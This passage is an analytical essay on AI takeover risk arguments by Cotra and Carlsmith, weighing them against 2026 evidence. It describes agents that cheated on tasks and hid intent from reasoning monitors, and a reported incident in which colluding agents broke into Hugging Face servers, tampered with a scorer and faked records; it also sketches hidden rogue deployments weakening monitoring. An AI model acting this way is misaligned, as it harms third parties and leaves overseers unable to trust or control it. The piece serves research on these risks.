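Cotra predicted that penalties would change how Alex cheats without making it honest. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues that fits this prediction well. They used a second model to detect cheating by reading an agent's written reasoning, where the agent often stated openly that it meant to cheat. This worked when the second model's verdicts didn't affect training. When they made the verdicts part of the reward and trained the agent heavily, it kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention. In 2026, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that models can learn similar concealment when developers penalise only their final actions, and that this concealment can carry over to new tasks.

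A model may conceal its cheating without planning to deceive anyone. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, models that had been told not to cheat often disguised their cheating in their written reasoning. When the researchers questioned one of these models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it could still identify the tricks as cheating, but it described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating. That resembles rationalisation more than the calculated patience Cotra attributed to Alex, but either would mislead a supervisor who relies on the written reasoning.

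### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra herself, both from the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, from the safety group Redwood Research, later spent six days at the company investigating what went wrong. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They got into its servers by combining exposed login details with software flaws.

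Cotra wrote that her initial idea of what had happened was fundamentally wrong. She had guessed that a few agents had escaped separately, and that reports of agents leaving each other notes were garbled or referred to files they had found by chance. She had also thought that they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks, but they already had a way to produce the answers. Perhaps 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given those tasks had started looking for ways to cheat. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work to check how they had found each answer. So they organised large projects to fool the scorer or tamper with it, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked.

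The agents' willingness to help each other surprised her too. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, sometimes under pressure from agents acting as recruiters. This is relevant to Karnofsky's argument, which gave little reason why copies that each wanted a high score would cooperate. Some of them had little to lose, since recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget or believed they could no longer pass. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which may explain part of the behaviour. Even so, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

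Her last surprise was how much effort the agents put into falsifying records. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in doing this, and about 7% of the records contained faked commands. All the fakes they found were small tests, and wherever agents explained their reasons, they wanted to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. The investigators couldn't rule out subtler fakes. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the material, and they didn't study how training had produced the behaviour.

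Cotra considers the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", measured from the cheating known six months earlier. She thinks that after another jump of that size, agents might try hard to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, and she expects them to be capable of it within about six months. Such a group could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until it controlled the development of later systems. METR had already raised the possibility of such a rogue deployment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the conclusion that these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a "minimal" version of one.

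The July agents went far beyond earlier cases in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, which are the measures of distance in her estimate. But they did not go far towards seeking lasting control. They were trying to pass their tasks, and their interest in Hugging Face fell sharply once many of them had reached the end of their runs and the break-in had revealed little about the scorer. The incident also does not settle the dispute with Turner, because agents with impossible tasks never had to choose between finishing the task and getting the score.

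### What fits badly

Cotra expected that ordinary safety training would eventually leave no misbehaviour for tests to find. Tests in 2026 still find plenty, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning fails to correct such behaviour in simple test environments. This could be seen as worse than her scenario, because developers can't remove even the cheating they know about, or as better, because the models are far from patiently hiding all their misbehaviour. The agents of July 2026, for example, tried to falsify their records but made little effort to hide their reasoning.

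There is also a serious case that alignment is proving tractable. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same opportunity as the models that cheated, and it reported the fault every time. In other experiments, correction did carry over to new situations. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a model that had learned to cheat and then received a fixed penalty whenever the researchers caught it cheating. Higher penalties cut its cheating on two sets of programming problems outside its training, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other, while its honest performance kept improving. When the researchers removed examples of cheating from the data before reinforcement learning began, cheating hardly appeared.

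*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave a model number puzzles and a file it was not supposed to read, and penalised internal activity that resembled a pattern they associated with cheating. The model cheated less on the puzzles and on chess problems it had never trained on. This method is close to the feedback on internal computation that Cotra thought might be safer but left out of her scenario. Turner, too, now finds alignment much easier than he expected in mid-2022.

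These results count against a simple version of Cotra's argument, in which training teaches a model only which behaviour is being checked. They are less decisive against the full version, because Cotra wrote that good behaviour would carry over from one safety test to the next whether a model was honest or had learned to anticipate tests, and that both sides might cite the same evidence for years. However, the models in the two penalty experiments were small, and it is hard to believe that they anticipated tests so cleverly. It is still unclear whether the same methods work on models that can tell when they are being watched.

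### Cotra's assumptions in 2026

Cotra's scenario centres on human judges, though it allows for some automatic scoring. She explained in a footnote that she focused on human feedback because many researchers were mostly optimistic about it, whereas they thought fully automatic rewards carried a high risk of misalignment. Developers now also rely on automatic checks of whether a proof or program is correct, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes. These checks make her examples of flattering a rater less central, but they make the basic problem easier to see, because a faulty test will accept the same cheat every time.

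Cotra's assumption that companies would race ahead has held up only partly. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026 that it had paused training that September, but this was a temporary pause at one company, not a decision to stop short of dangerous models.

The assumption that companies would make only a naive safety effort now looks too pessimistic about what they attempt. Four companies let METR examine their most capable internal models, and OpenAI has adopted safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It is less clear how much these efforts achieve. OpenAI meant its agents to be isolated, but by its own account agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Safety cases depend largely on test results, as Li and colleagues note, and the newest models are the best at recognising when they are being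 tested.

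## How did Carlsmith reach his probability, and does the method hold up?

Cotra asked what would happen if companies raced ahead and took only basic precautions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith asked how likely a catastrophe is without making either assumption. He divided the path to catastrophe into six steps, estimated the probability of each assuming all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the results.

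### Which systems he had in mind

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems. These have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They also engage in agentic planning, meaning they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Finally, they have strategic awareness, meaning their model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. The Go program AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the Go board. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it chooses its words to bring something about.

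Carlsmith counts unintended behaviour as misaligned only when it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI trader that steals from its owner is misaligned, while one that loses money because it misjudged a share price is just incompetent. He worries mainly about misaligned power-seeking ("PS"), because a system that isn't trying to keep power won't resist when people try to correct it.

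Carlsmith's estimate depends on whether systems are practically PS-aligned, which is an easier standard than being fully PS-aligned. A system is fully PS-aligned if it would not seek power in misaligned ways on any input that the laws of physics allow. It is practically PS-aligned if it doesn't do so on any input it will actually receive. If an AI would copy itself to outside servers only when given an administrator's password, it is not fully PS-aligned, but it is practically PS-aligned as long as nobody gives it one. Developers can therefore achieve practical alignment by limiting what a system can do and which situations it encounters, even if its objectives are imperfect.

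### Six steps to 5%

| What happens by 2070 | His probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in misaligned ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
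| This grows until AI systems have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the figure for feasibility on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's research and by expert opinion. His main reason for the incentives figure is that planning is useful. Running a company or a research programme means choosing actions by their likely results, and an AI that can't do this leaves much of the work to people. The remaining 20% covers the chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems could do the job instead. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with little of the broad understanding that driving might seem to need.

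Carlsmith found alignment harder to judge. He expected full PS-alignment to be very difficult, because developers select systems by how they behave and don't directly control or understand the systems' objectives. He thought practical PS-alignment might be manageable. Training strongly against every visible attempt to gain power could help a lot, ordinary testing should expose many problems, and companies that released a doubtful system would risk lawsuits and regulation. But a system might successfully pretend to be aligned, or be so profitable that somebody used it despite doubts about its alignment.

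If safe systems are that much harder to build, Carlsmith thinks trillion-dollar damage is more likely than not, since the least careful developers would go ahead and put pressure on the rest. Damage on that scale is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but still falls far short of ending human control, so he gives only 40% to disempowerment. In the last step, he leaves a 5% chance that the future would go well without humans in charge, though he said he had not thought much about this step.

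Carlsmith asked readers not to rely heavily on any of these numbers. His result ranged from about 1% with low estimates for every step to about 40% with high ones, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate steps, so it is unclear which he had changed.

### What happens to the number in 2026

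The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 clearly planned, and they took account of who might be checking them. It is less obvious that a single system of this kind can meet the definition of advanced capability, which requires almost fully automating a set of powerful tasks, such as hacking or research, at a level above the best people. But one such set is enough, and the deadline is more than forty years away. A probability close to 100% now seems more reasonable for feasibility than 65%. A figure close to 100% also seems reasonable for incentives, because companies are already building agents as fast as they can.

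As an illustration, treat both of those steps as certain and leave the others alone:

1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%.

This calculation uses Carlsmith's old numbers, and its result may be close to his revised estimate only by coincidence. His probabilities for the later premises probably need to change too. When he gave 40% to alignment being so much harder, he noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress on it. If APS systems are arriving already, researchers had about five years. On the other hand, they can now study real agents, and some of the training results are encouraging. His definition also includes fairly weak systems, some of which would not be very threatening even in large numbers, so meeting it does not by itself imply imminent danger.

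Even if further progress in AI made those first two steps certain, the result wouldn't rise much above 10%. The two 40% estimates matter more, because raising both to 80% in Carlsmith's original calculation would give about 21%.

### Why his conclusion is weaker than Cotra's

If the AI systems are feasible and people have incentives to build them, Carlsmith's figures imply a 10.4% chance that AI systems disempower humanity. Cotra put the chance above 50% under her conditions. Much of the difference arises because Carlsmith expects people to notice trouble and react, which Cotra's conditions largely rule out.

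Carlsmith expects "warning shots", in which people catch systems that try to seize power but are too weak to succeed. His examples are systems that lie to humans, break out of contained environments, access resources without permission or manipulate their reward. The July 2026 incident fits at least two of these descriptions.

However, Carlsmith thinks relying on such warnings is too optimistic. Like Cotra, he thinks penalties might only teach a system which lies people detect, and that a more capable system would wait for a better chance. People could then mistake the lack of warnings for success. Even if everyone understood the danger, some would continue for profit or advantage. He compares this to climate change, which got worse even after scientists began to form a consensus in the 1980s.

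Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, was much more pessimistic when he reviewed the report. He thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so a warning on that scale might never come. He also thought people would fail to act on one that did. Covid-19, for example, had cost about ten trillion dollars, and he expected governments to keep allowing research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reaction against nuclear power after the much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If an AI killed 50 million people and everyone knew it, he could imagine bans on AI research and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres.

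Some of the gap between Carlsmith and Cotra may come from a real disagreement about training. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith gave some weight to the idea that, with AIs, "maybe they just do what you train them to do". He also doubted that evolution's failure to make humans care about reproductive success is much evidence about what will happen when developers are watching for that kind of failure and trying to prevent it.

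### Does multiplying six numbers give too low an answer?

Soares's main objection to the method was that people don't like to sound certain, which makes the result depend on how many steps there are. Someone who gives each step about 50% will end up near 1.6% with six steps and near 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worried that the number of steps had produced it.

Carlsmith had anticipated this and offered a version with three steps: APS systems become feasible (65%), alignment is much harder than building something attractive but misaligned (35%), and the misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe (20%). This also gives about 5%, but it is weak confirmation because he had grown used to the six-step version and deliberately kept his answers consistent. He also pointed out that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong.

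Soares showed how the same bias could work in the other direction. If humanity needs three things to survive, with chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, its probability of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive without all three. That is a fair answer, but it also applies to catastrophe if catastrophe can happen without all six steps.

Carlsmith accepts that a catastrophe could happen in ways his estimate leaves out. Somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity even if there was little money in it, and a system that didn't meet his definition might seek power anyway. He therefore regards 5% as a lower bound, though he would add only a percentage point or two. He later told Soares that he didn't think these cases made up close to half the risk.

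Correlation between the steps is a harder problem. Soares mentioned the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Trump got through them all, and whatever carried him through the early stages presumably helped him in the later ones. Conditional probabilities should account for this, but it is hard to vividly imagine that three unlikely things have already happened and then judge the fourth. Carlsmith answered that the common cause, such as Trump being a good campaigner, should be its own step. He couldn't see what cause would link early AI with difficult alignment. But he did see a link between trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment, and considered raising his probability for disempowerment as a result.

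Carlsmith also gave reasons to suspect his estimate was too high. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. He tried to adjust for both, but his adjustments were guesses.

### What other people put in

Open Philanthropy collected reviews from twelve people, many of them philosophers or AI researchers, and most of them filled in their own numbers. Six gave an overall probability of 2% or less, and three gave 30% or more. The forecasting company Good Judgment then put the argument to superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, who gave their final figures in May 2023. The reviewers in the table are Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo and David Thorstad.

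| Step | Original report | Superforecasters | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 30% | 77% | 75% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 15% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 30% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 75% | 98% | 98% |
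| Overall | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 65% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters gave the first three steps higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Their overall estimate was lower because they expected people to contain the damage and were less sure that losing control would be a catastrophe. They disagreed with him most about disempowerment, giving it one eighth of his probability. Asked separately about a longer period, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070.

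Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how well their record carried over to questions about the distant future, and he thought the last step was partly a question of ethics. The first two reasons are hard to assess from outside. The third is sound, but the last step accounts for only a small part of the disagreement. Before that step, Carlsmith's figures give a 5.4% chance of disempowerment, while multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives about 0.5%.

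Soares used the three-step version and gave 85%, 95% and 95%, or about 77% overall. He then tried the six steps, got 69%, and suspected that his true estimate was higher than either. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, though he gave 65% as his overall probability. These gaps suggest that the format lowers the answers of people who are very worried, but this effect can't explain a range from 77% to one in five million.

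Some of the low estimates depended on slow progress in AI. The philosopher David Wallace put the chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 at only 10%, and his overall probability was about 2%. If feasibility were certain and his other answers stayed the same, his overall probability would be about 17%. But he would probably change those answers, because he suspected that nobody could build APS systems without first understanding AI goals much better.

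### Is "an APS system that seeks power" the right idea?

Garfinkel raised more basic doubts in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Thousands of people with different skills built the International Space Station, using many separate pieces of software. If AI systems take over such work, the result may look more like an institution than like one enormous mind. Comparisons with human psychology would then be less useful, and the danger might come from how the parts interact. Garfinkel found this prospect less frightening, partly because people could stay involved at important points. Carlsmith agreed that the distinction might matter. He said that Google is an agent in some sense, but that predicting its behaviour as if it were a very big human would often give wrong answers.

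Katja Grace, who had commented on Carlsmith's work, made a broader set of objections to the usual case for AI risk in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). In her account, that case begins with the claim that superhuman systems are likely to be "goal-directed", a term she found vague. If the kind of planning that is economically useful is not the kind that leads to power-seeking, this vagueness is a problem for Carlsmith's steps about feasibility and incentives. Carlsmith tried to avoid the problem by requiring a system to be enough like a human planner that the same predictions work for both, but he admitted that people might still use a weak sense of "planning" at one point in the argument and a strong one at another.

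Grace also argues that AI goals might not be fundamentally opposed to human values, which bears on both alignment and whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that AI goals and human values could differ more than people commonly suppose. Grace also challenges the argument for disempowerment on the grounds that humans don't owe their dominance to individual intelligence alone. Carlsmith had conceded a similar point, noting that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled them. Karnofsky's argument avoids this objection because it relies on the number of AIs rather than their individual intelligence. Grace concludes that the case for catastrophe is not overwhelming, which is compatible with Carlsmith's 5% estimate.

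### Would misaligned systems want that much power?

Thorstad has since developed his doubts about alignment and power-seeking into a full paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He works from Carlsmith's 2025 chapter, which kept the 2070 date and almost the same six premises. Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but denies that this shows what an agent will do. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's argument needs AI systems that care so little about human disempowerment that they would accept it to get what they want. Misalignment alone doesn't make an AI dangerous, since one that slightly overvalues green tea is also misaligned.

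Carlsmith replied to a similar objection that people's restraint depends on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This shows that power is tempting when it is easy to get, but Thorstad's point was about harm, and crossing a street harms nobody. Thorstad also asks for proof that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power, which is more than Carlsmith's argument requires. Carlsmith needs only some of the systems in use to do so, and their efforts can add up.

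Thorstad thinks language models are less likely than older systems to misunderstand what people want. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave good moral reasons. But Carlsmith had warned that a capable system would know what people wanted to hear, whatever its objectives. The July 2026 agents are a better test, because most of them acted against their own moral judgement.

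Thorstad is more persuasive about the mathematics. In 2021 Alexander Turner, who later criticised Cotra's argument, proved with colleagues that for most ways of assigning rewards, an agent does better by keeping its options open. In a simplified case, a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with nine states and stay in whichever it likes best. If ten different rewards are shuffled at random among the ten states, shutting down is best in only one case out of ten. The result changes if the shutdown state is replaced with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, which has 90 harmless states, such as counting sheep, and which the agent can never leave. Dreamland is then best in 90 cases out of 99.

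So either developers could make agents safe by giving them enough sheep to count, or counting possible rewards is a poor guide to what a trained agent will want. Thorstad favours the second conclusion because training does not shuffle rewards at random, just as a decent person did not come close to being someone who enjoys robbing old ladies. Belrose and Pope made much the same criticism of counting possible goals.

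This does little to weaken Carlsmith's argument, since he mentioned versions of the theorem only in footnotes. He treated the link between misalignment and power-seeking as an empirical claim that could turn out false, and listed it among the places where his abstractions were most likely to mislead. Thorstad's paper gives reasons to lower the 40% for alignment, but it does not support the 0.1% he gave in his earlier review. That would require showing that the claim is almost certainly false, which is much harder than showing that nobody has proved it.
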